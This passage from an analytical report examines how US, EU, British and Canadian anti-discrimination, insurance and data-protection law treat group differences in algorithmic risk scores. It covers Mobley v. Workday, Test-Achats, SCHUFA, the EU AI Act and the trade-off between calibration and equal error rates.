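Legal scholars disagree about whether *Ricci* lets a company correct an algorithm after seeing its effects on different races. Joshua Kroll and colleagues warned in 2017 that it might not. Pauline Kim replied that New Haven's error was to upset the expectations of people who had already taken the exam by taking away their results. A company that improves a model before using it on anyone does not do this. *Ricci* supports her reading, because it allows employers to consider in advance how to design a test that is fair to everyone.

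Hellman's preferred remedy is to let an algorithm use race to improve its predictions, and she argues that this can sometimes be lawful. She distinguishes it from setting different thresholds for people who pose the same risk. She wrote before the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023, and that decision makes her position harder to defend.

Gail Heriot objects that almost every hiring requirement affects some protected group more than another, so disparate-impact law makes almost every requirement presumptively illegal. She argues that employers can then protect themselves only by watching how many people of each race they hire. NWLC, a women's-rights group, replies that the law makes employers use job-related criteria. Heriot's objection is strongest when courts demand a lot of proof that a criterion is useful. If courts accept modest proof, an employer with an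 informative score has little reason to aim for racial totals, but the law also protects fewer applicants.

### Rules that prescribe a statistical comparison

Neither the Constitution nor Title VII requires equal error rates, and laws that specify a comparison between groups generally use a different one. The First Step Act of 2018, which led to PATTERN, requires the Attorney General to compare reoffending rates among prisoners with the same classification and look for unwarranted differences between demographic groups, which is a check of predictive parity. New York City requires annual audits of automated hiring tools. The audits report how often the tools select members of each sex and racial group, which measures demographic parity.

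The 1978 hiring guidelines come closer to a rule about errors. They describe a test as unfair when one group scores lower than another without a corresponding difference in job performance. This definition could catch a test that rejects many good workers from one group. But it compares group averages, so a calibrated score with unequal error rates can pass when the groups' average performance differs.

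California comes closest to leaving the choice of fairness measure open. A 2019 law requires counties that use pretrial risk scores to test them for accuracy and for any "disparate effect or bias" by sex, race or ethnicity. An evaluator could report false-positive rates as part of this test, but the law does not require counties to equalise them.

### Federal agencies abandon disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Paretti, Gokturk and Asghar, *Trump Administration Moves to Eliminate Federal Government’s Use of Disparate Impact Theory*).

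For criminal justice, the most important change came in December 2025, when the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI bans discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including many police forces, courts and prisons. Private individuals have been unable to sue under such rules since 2001, so only the federal government could have used them against a risk score. The Transportation Department repealed its rules in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department did so in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a similar rule from the health department.

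In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 would make a disparate-impact case much harder to win. It concludes that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions by race. It proposes three limits:

- An employer need show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Courts should presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job.
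- The person suing must prove that the specific practice caused the gap.
- The person suing must also prove that an alternative would work equally well, including in cost.

Under the first limit, even a score that predicts poorly would probably survive a legal challenge. The third limit would rule out most proposals to equalise error rates, and a reasonable dispute about an alternative's cost would be enough to protect the employer.

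The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion treats disparate impact as a way of detecting hidden intent. This fits poorly with *Griggs*, where the Court imposed liability despite a finding of no discriminatory intent. The office answers that the finding was controversial and that the company's history suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination. The opinion also gives employers conflicting guidance. It treats refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact as evidence of discrimination, but describes a neutral change made to alter the racial balance as intentional discrimination.

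The opinion does not change Title VII or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Former agency leaders called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). A company that relied on the opinion and stopped checking its scores could still lose a suit brought by applicants.

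The EEOC has nevertheless acted on it, voting in October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The same month, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the White House was reviewing a plan to withdraw the agency's decades-old hiring guidelines.

Lending rules have changed too. On 29 October 2026, two organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three protections against discrimination in credit (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It is the second suit over the change.

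### The Workday case

Private suits matter more now that federal agencies are withdrawing. The most prominent one about automated scoring is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Workday sells software that helps employers sort job applications. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, Derek Mobley and four other applicants over 40 say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview. The lawsuit also alleges discrimination by race, sex and disability.

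Workday does not employ these applicants. Law and the Workplace (2025) explains that Mobley sued the company as an "agent" of the employers, and in July 2024 Lin let the claims proceed. If this theory succeeds, both the seller of a score and the organisation that uses it could be liable for its effects. The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the agency relied on algorithm guidance that it later deleted.

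In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let claims under California law continue, along with a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as employment gaps. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company's reply that its technology considers only qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability". The reply answers a claim of disparate treatment but not one of disparate impact, because a neutral input can still act as a proxy for a protected trait.

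On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination and to refuse the other applicants permission to sue as a class. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its software scored most of the people who joined, and that the applicants' own expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

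Equal rejection rates with and without the software would be evidence that it did not cause the rejections. But these applicants are not a random sample, and comparing their experiences cannot show whether the software rejected older people more often than younger ones. The missing ages are a more serious problem, similar to the one insurers faced when they stopped recording customers' sex. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

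The Office of Legal Counsel left age discrimination out of its opinion, so the age claim does not depend on whether courts accept the opinion's reasoning. The opinion's strict view of causation could make the race and sex claims harder to prove.

### Neutral rules chosen for their effects

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case that could affect public agencies trying to reduce group gaps without using race. Montgomery County, Maryland, chooses pupils for four selective middle schools by lottery. Pupils at more affluent schools need higher test scores to enter the lottery than pupils at poorer ones, a practice called local norming. A group of parents says the county designed this rule to reduce the number of Asian American pupils, who are concentrated in affluent schools. The county denies discriminating and says Asian American pupils have the highest admission rate of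 any racial group (Stohr 2026, *Supreme Court to Weigh Case Over Race and School Admissions*).

The lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American pupils' share of places was not below their share of applicants. The parents argue that this is the wrong comparison. In a hypothetical example, Asian American pupils are 35% of applicants, and a new rule reduces their share of places from 50% to 40%. They are still overrepresented relative to the applicant pool, but they have lost a fifth of the places they had under the old rule. The Supreme Court will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a neutral policy is intentionally discriminatory (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*).

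A decision for the parents could make it legally riskier for a county to remove an input such as neighbourhood from a risk score to narrow a racial gap. White defendants might sue because the change raised their false-positive rate, even if it remained below that of Black defendants. They would still have to prove that the county acted because of race, and a county that removed the input because it predicted poorly would have a good defence. But the Court could decide only what evidence the parents need to continue their suit, without settling when such a rule is lawful.

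### Unfair discrimination in insurance

"Discrimination" has a different meaning in insurance law. Most states forbid premiums that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Under the model law that many states have followed, premiums are unfairly discriminatory if the differences between them do not fairly reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. An insurer can therefore break the law by charging two equally risky drivers different prices, but it can usually charge one group more on average if that group's claims cost more.

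This standard is close to calibration and, like actuarial fairness, does not specify which facts an insurer must use. States address that separately by banning particular factors. Many ban the use of race, and California bans the use of sex in car insurance. In individual and small-group health insurance, the federal Affordable Care Act lets insurers vary premiums only by age, location, tobacco use and the number of people covered.

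In 2021, Colorado added a test of group effects for insurers that use outside consumer data, or algorithms and models based on such data. Using such data or models is unfair discrimination if the use correlates with a protected characteristic, produces a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, and the outcome exceeds the reasonable correlation with losses and costs. The last condition ties the test to calibration, because it permits group differences that reflect losses and costs. If Colorado insurers using such data had charged the Washington, D.C., premiums, the premium gap between Black and white drivers would probably pass the test, because the gap in their claims was larger. The premium gap for Hispanic drivers would invite more scrutiny, because it was $35 larger than the gap in claims.

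Colorado's insurance regulator first required life insurers to set up internal controls for these models, and in 2025 extended the requirement to car and health insurers. In 2023 it drafted a numerical test for life insurance. Insurers would estimate each applicant's race from name and address, then compare approval rates and premiums across racial groups after adjusting for age, sex, tobacco use, and the type and size of policy. If the test found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, the insurer would have to investigate which outside data caused it.

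The draft test does not compare claims, so it cannot show by itself whether a gap exceeds the difference in risk. It works better as a first screen. Because it adjusts for only a few factors, it could flag a premium that is calibrated for every group.

Colorado's broader AI statute, signed in May 2024, covered high-risk systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and other important matters. It required the companies that build and use them to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. The definition relied on existing discrimination law and did not specify whether scores should be calibrated or have equal error rates. Insurers that complied with the 2021 insurance statute would also satisfy this one. In August 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, legislators postponed the start date from February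 to 30 June 2026.

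## European, British and Canadian law on group differences in scores

EU law divides discrimination into direct and indirect, neither of which requires intent. This division resembles the one in US law between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

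### The proportionality test

An organisation can defend a score with unequal effects by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, added that the harm must not be out of proportion to that aim. The case concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district to prevent tampering.

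Suppose a bank uses the scores of groups A and B to predict default, and refuses a loan to everyone who scores 0.7. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, and the score helps achieve it. The score is necessary only if no less harmful method works as well. Equalising the error rates would make the predictions less accurate, so the bank, like the employer in the US example, could reject that alternative. The bank would find it harder to defend using an input that widens the gap and adds little accuracy.

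Even then, a court could find the harm excessive. Error rates fit most naturally into this step of the European test, which has no separate counterpart in Title VII. They show that 36% of the reliable borrowers in A are denied a loan, compared with 8.6% in B.

Direct discrimination generally has no such defence. In 2018 Finland's anti-discrimination tribunal ruled against a credit company whose score gave men fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The company had refused a man credit without looking at his own income, and he would have got it if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal did not accept the company's reliance on population statistics as a justification.

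The EU's equality directives leave large gaps. The rules on race cover work, social protection, education, and goods and services. Those on sex cover work, social security and, since 2004, goods and services. Those on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover only work. None of them covers bail or sentencing, so a defendant would usually have to rely on national law or the European Convention on Human Rights.

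### What courts compare

European courts usually begin by comparing how often a rule excludes each group, which is closest to demographic parity. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The Court of Justice thought this gap did not look large enough to suggest indirect discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for years. The gap looks larger if a court compares the employees who failed the condition, because women were 1.38 times as likely as men to fail it, while men were only 1.12 times as likely as women to meet it.

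The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, used a similar comparison in *D.H. v. Czech Republic* (2007). In Ostrava, 50.3% of Roma pupils attended special schools for children with learning difficulties, compared with 1.8% of other pupils. The government cited psychological tests to justify the difference, but the Court rejected this because the tests had been designed for the majority population and might be biased against Roma children.

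No EU court has chosen between calibration and equal error rates in a leading judgment. A claimant can use exclusion rates alone to show a disadvantage, and the court then considers whether it is justified. *D.H.* shows that a score's reliability for a particular group can matter to the justification, but the Court did not say how to measure that reliability.

### Test-Achats and the insurers' statistics

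The EU's 2004 directive on sex discrimination in goods and services required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let national governments permit differences where sex was a determining risk factor and accurate data supported them. Every member state used this exemption for at least one type of insurance. Belgium used it only for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law.

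The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, presented the insurers' case for actuarial fairness as an argument about equality. It said that equal treatment means treating like cases alike and different cases differently. Insurers use statistics to sort customers into risk categories, and those statistics can show different risks for men and women. On this view, different premiums reflect different situations.

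In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument. It held that whether two situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the law in question. The directive aimed at equal premiums and described sex-based differences as exemptions, so it was based on the assumption that men and women were comparable. An exemption with no time limit worked against that aim and was therefore incompatible with the ban on sex discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012.

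Better statistics could not have changed this result, because the exemption already required accurate data. But the Court only held the Council to its own stated aim. It did not establish that sex-based premiums would have been unlawful if the Council had never regulated them.

Advocate General Juliane Kokott (2010), the Court's adviser in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, had gone further. She accepted that insurers must usually assess groups, but argued that some groupings are unacceptable however well they predict. She said a health insurer could not acceptably set premiums by skin colour, even though skin-cancer risk varies with it, and she saw no reason to protect people less against sex discrimination, since people cannot influence their sex or their race. She also objected that insurers were using sex as a convenient substitute for things that are harder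 to record, such as work, diet and smoking.

That last objection is weaker than the first. Sex still predicts life expectancy even though early death has other causes, and a premium can be calibrated by sex without sex causing the difference. Kokott's stronger point is about who should bear the cost when an insurer does not know how a man lives and so bases his premium on the habits of other men.

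The Court moved closer to her view in 2014. Finland used the different life expectancies of men and women to calculate some lump-sum compensation for work injuries, so an injured man received less than a woman of the same age. The Court ruled against this, partly because such a generalisation could treat individual men unfairly.

*Test-Achats* did not require equal average premiums for men and women, because insurers may still use true risk factors that are correlated with sex, such as engine size. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) also allow insurers to keep recording customers' sex to monitor their portfolios and set internal prices, provided that no individual's premium depends on it. Insurers could therefore probably collect the data needed to calculate the discrimination-free premium.

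The Commission thought the ruling did not apply to employers' pension schemes, where a separate directive allowed different benefits for men and women if actuarial data supported them. US federal law does the reverse, since *Manhart* and *Norris* forbid sex-based differences in workplace pensions but do not cover policies sold directly to the public.

### Age and disability

EU law does not forbid insurers from charging a 20-year-old driver more than a 50-year-old, although this relies on the same kind of statistics as pricing by sex. Kokott distinguished age from sex because age changes naturally. Everyone who reaches 50 was once 20, so people who pay more at one age may pay less at another. This reasoning does not extend to disability, which some people have all their lives and others never have.

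A directive proposed in 2008 would extend protection for both characteristics beyond employment, but would still let insurers use them. The European Commission explained that the directive would treat two people of different ages as being in different situations when they buy life insurance. The legal result thus depends heavily on whether legislators describe the people being compared as being in similar situations.

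The proposed EU directive on equal treatment needs the agreement of every member state. The Commission planned to withdraw it in 2025 but changed its mind, as Iraola Iribarren and Soler (2025) reported for Euronews. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2025), a progress report from that November, shows that work on it was continuing. The European Commission's *Letter to Ministers* lists the proposal among its priorities for 2026.

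### SCHUFA and automated decisions

Data-protection law restricts some scores whether or not they discriminate. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. It allows such decisions, with safeguards, where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

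In December 2023 the Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the customer could be left without protection, since the lender often does not know how the bureau produced the score.

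A second ruling that day limited what SCHUFA could put into its scores. The bureau had kept records of people's release from bankruptcy debts for three years, although the public register deleted them after six months. The Court held that the bureau could not keep them longer than the register did, even though lenders considered them useful for prediction.

The Court strengthened the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. A company must explain in understandable terms how it used the person's data, and handing over a complex formula is not enough. It might, for example, explain how different data would have changed the result. This helps people challenge their own scores, but it does not show whether the score is calibrated or has equal error rates across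 groups, because checking either requires data on many people.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person, or on their personality. Profiling means automatically evaluating things such as someone's behaviour, reliability or finances. The law firm Wiggin repeats an official example, a police system that uses only age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

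The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* emphasises that the ban is narrow. The Act's *Annex III* lists tools that assess the risk of reoffending, but not solely from profiling, as "high-risk" systems. (Elsewhere in this report, "high-risk" describes a person with a high score.) It is hard to say whether a score like COMPAS would be banned or classed as high-risk, because it profiles people automatically but also draws on convictions, which are verifiable facts. Its calibration and error rates would not determine which category it falls into.

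Annex III also covers AI that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits, estimates creditworthiness, sets prices for life and health insurance, or helps judges apply the law to facts. It does not list car or home insurance. The Act applies only to AI systems, so a simple points table like Burgess's might fall outside it.

An agency cannot avoid the rules just by leaving the final decision to a person. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on a system's intended purpose. Systems that perform minor tasks, such as preparatory work, can be exempt unless they profile people.

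Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must check their data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public authorities, and organisations that score people for credit or for life and health insurance, must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, according to an introduction to the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. None of these duties specifies a statistical criterion of fairness, so a provider could test for calibration and leave error rates unequal, or test for equal error rates and leave the scores miscalibrated.

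Testing for either usually requires data on group membership, which data-protection law restricts for characteristics such as ethnic origin and health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act that July, makes it easier to use such data to detect and correct bias. The Act already provided for an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to organisations that use those systems and to other AI systems, possibly including those that price car insurance.

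The exception applies only if the organisation shows that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The organisation may not share the sensitive data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. An auditor could use the exception to calculate false-positive rates by ethnic origin. A lender could hardly use it to apply separate thresholds to every new applicant, because it would have to keep collecting data on each applicant's group indefinitely. Sex and age are not in the specially protected category, so ordinary data-protection rules apply to them.

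The amendment also postponed the main rules, partly because technical standards were late. As of December 2026 the dates are:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime from profiling or personality alone | 2 February 2025 |
| Wider exception for using sensitive data against bias | Summer 2026 |
| Duties for the high-risk uses described above | 2 December 2027 |
| Compliance by older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

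If a private insurer's or lender's system is already on the market when the duties begin, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Regulators have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum found no announced enforcement action under any of the Act's bans.

### Which criteria fit EU law

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell reject the choice between calibration and equal error rates as a starting point. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), they call a fairness criterion "bias-preserving" if a perfect predictor of the outcome label would always satisfy it, because such a predictor would reproduce any inequality in the records. Calibration, predictive parity and error-rate balance are all bias-preserving, but demographic parity is not. They argue that EU law aims to reduce existing inequality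 as well as prevent new discrimination, so anyone who relies on a bias-preserving criterion should have to justify it.

They recommend conditional demographic disparity as initial evidence. It compares a group's share of the people who get the bad result with its share of those who get the good one. Group A makes up 75% of the people labelled high-risk (600 of 800) and 33% of those labelled low-risk (400 of 1,200), which is a large disparity. The next step is to repeat the comparison among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. If everyone who scores 0.7 has missed a loan payment and nobody who scores 0.2 has, the disparity disappears among people with the same payment history.

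The answer therefore depends on which factors count as legitimate, which Wachter and colleagues leave to the courts. Their criticism is most persuasive where the label is unreliable, as arrests can be. Where the label is accurate, as death is in life insurance, departing from it makes one group subsidise another. That subsidy may be justified, but justifying it requires an argument for solidarity as well as a criticism of the data.

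In *Beyond Incompatibility* (2025), Meike Zehlike and colleagues take the conflict as given and look for a compromise. Their method blends three versions of a score, one calibrated within groups and one for each of the two balance conditions, using weights that the user chooses. They suggest that legislators or courts could set different weights for different uses.

A halfway compromise on labels gives an idea of the effect. If we make only half of the changes needed to equalise the error rates of A and B, the figures are:

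| | Original labels: A, B | Halfway: A, B | Equal error rates: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 36%, 9% | 30%, 16% | 24%, 24% |
| False-negative rate | 16%, 53% | 30%, 49% | 44%, 44% |
| PPV | 70%, 70% | 70%, 58% | 70%, 50% |

The theorems still apply to the compromise, which leaves both kinds of inequality in place. But it makes the choice explicit, and a court could ask an organisation to defend its weights under the proportionality test.

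Any method that adjusts results by group must also avoid direct discrimination. EU law permits some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but the Court of Justice has limited it. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women for jobs in which they were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions for individual men. Automatic group thresholds look more like the rule rejected in *Kalanke*.

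Hilde Weerts, Raphaële Xenidis and colleagues argued in 2023 that no metric can replace the legal test, because courts decide from the context what is comparable and justified. *Test-Achats* supports their argument, since the case depended on the meaning of "comparable", which no calculation could have settled.

### Britain

The Equality Act 2010 makes the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination but applies it more widely, including to most public functions. In *Essop* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a test that civil servants had to pass for promotion. The pass rate for ethnic-minority candidates was 40% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Court held that the candidates could show a disadvantage without explaining the gap, though their employer could still try to justify the test.

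Using an input that matches a protected characteristic exactly can be direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people swim free from pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords found direct sex discrimination against a man of 61 who had to pay when his wife, also 61, did not. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that some algorithms could directly discriminate in this way, which would leave their users without a proportionality defence. Using a looser proxy, such as a district where 80% of people belong to one group, would normally be at most indirect discrimination.

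The Act has exceptions for insurance. Insurers may take account of disability if they use relevant information from a source they can reasonably rely on and the resulting treatment is reasonable. They may also use age, but any risk assessment must use relevant and reliable information. The exception for sex now covers only contracts made before 21 December 2012, so the rule from *Test-Achats* still applies in Britain after its departure from the EU. The Act has no comparable exception that allows insurers to price by race.

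The public sector equality duty also requires public authorities to give "due regard" to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality. It applies when a prison service chooses a risk score, but not when a judge passes sentence.

The Court of Appeal showed what the public sector equality duty can require in *Bridges* (2020), a case about police use of facial recognition in South Wales. Of the software's alerts, 82% were false for women and 66% for men. Nobody could calculate false-positive rates, which also depend on how many people correctly triggered no alert, because the police had almost immediately deleted the data of everyone who triggered none. The court found that the police had breached the duty by never properly checking whether the software was biased. It did not need to find that the software was biased or to choose an acceptable error rate.

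### Canada

Canada's Supreme Court accepted sex-based insurance prices two decades before the EU ban took effect. In *Zurich Insurance Co. v. Ontario* (1992), Michael Bates, who had a clean driving record, complained that he paid more for car insurance because he was young, male and single. Ontario allowed insurers to make such distinctions on "reasonable and bona fide grounds".

The majority held that a distinction was reasonable if it followed sound and accepted insurance practice and there was no practical alternative. Statistics showed that young single men had more accidents, and in 1983, when Bates complained, insurers lacked the data to set premiums another way. Two judges dissented. One of them, Beverley McLachlin, objected that insurers could not rely on a lack of alternatives when they had not collected the data needed to find any.

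The majority also warned insurers not to keep relying on these statistics without looking for alternatives. The result therefore depended on what insurers could reasonably have known at the time. An insurer that can now record mileage and braking would have a harder case than Zurich did. Under the Court of Justice's reasoning in *Test-Achats*, however, the exemption would have failed even if insurers had no alternatives.

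*Ewert v. Canada* (2018) concerned what a prison service must know about its scores. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The Service had known of this concern since 2000 but kept using the tools without finding out whether they did.

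The Supreme Court ruled that the Service had broken a statute requiring it to take all reasonable steps to keep information about prisoners accurate. The majority held that this duty covered test results, rejecting the government's argument that it covered only facts in a prisoner's file. At a minimum, the Service had to research whether the tools worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and might then have to change them or stop using them. Ewert's constitutional claims failed on the evidence, so the ruling does not establish that the tools overstated anyone's risk.

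The statute's accuracy requirement is closer to calibration than to equal error rates, but the Court did not specify a test. A tool could rank Indigenous prisoners correctly and still give them scores that are too high or too low. The research might not help Indigenous prisoners. The US federal score PATTERN underestimated the risk of Native American men, and correcting an error like that would move more of them into the higher-risk group.
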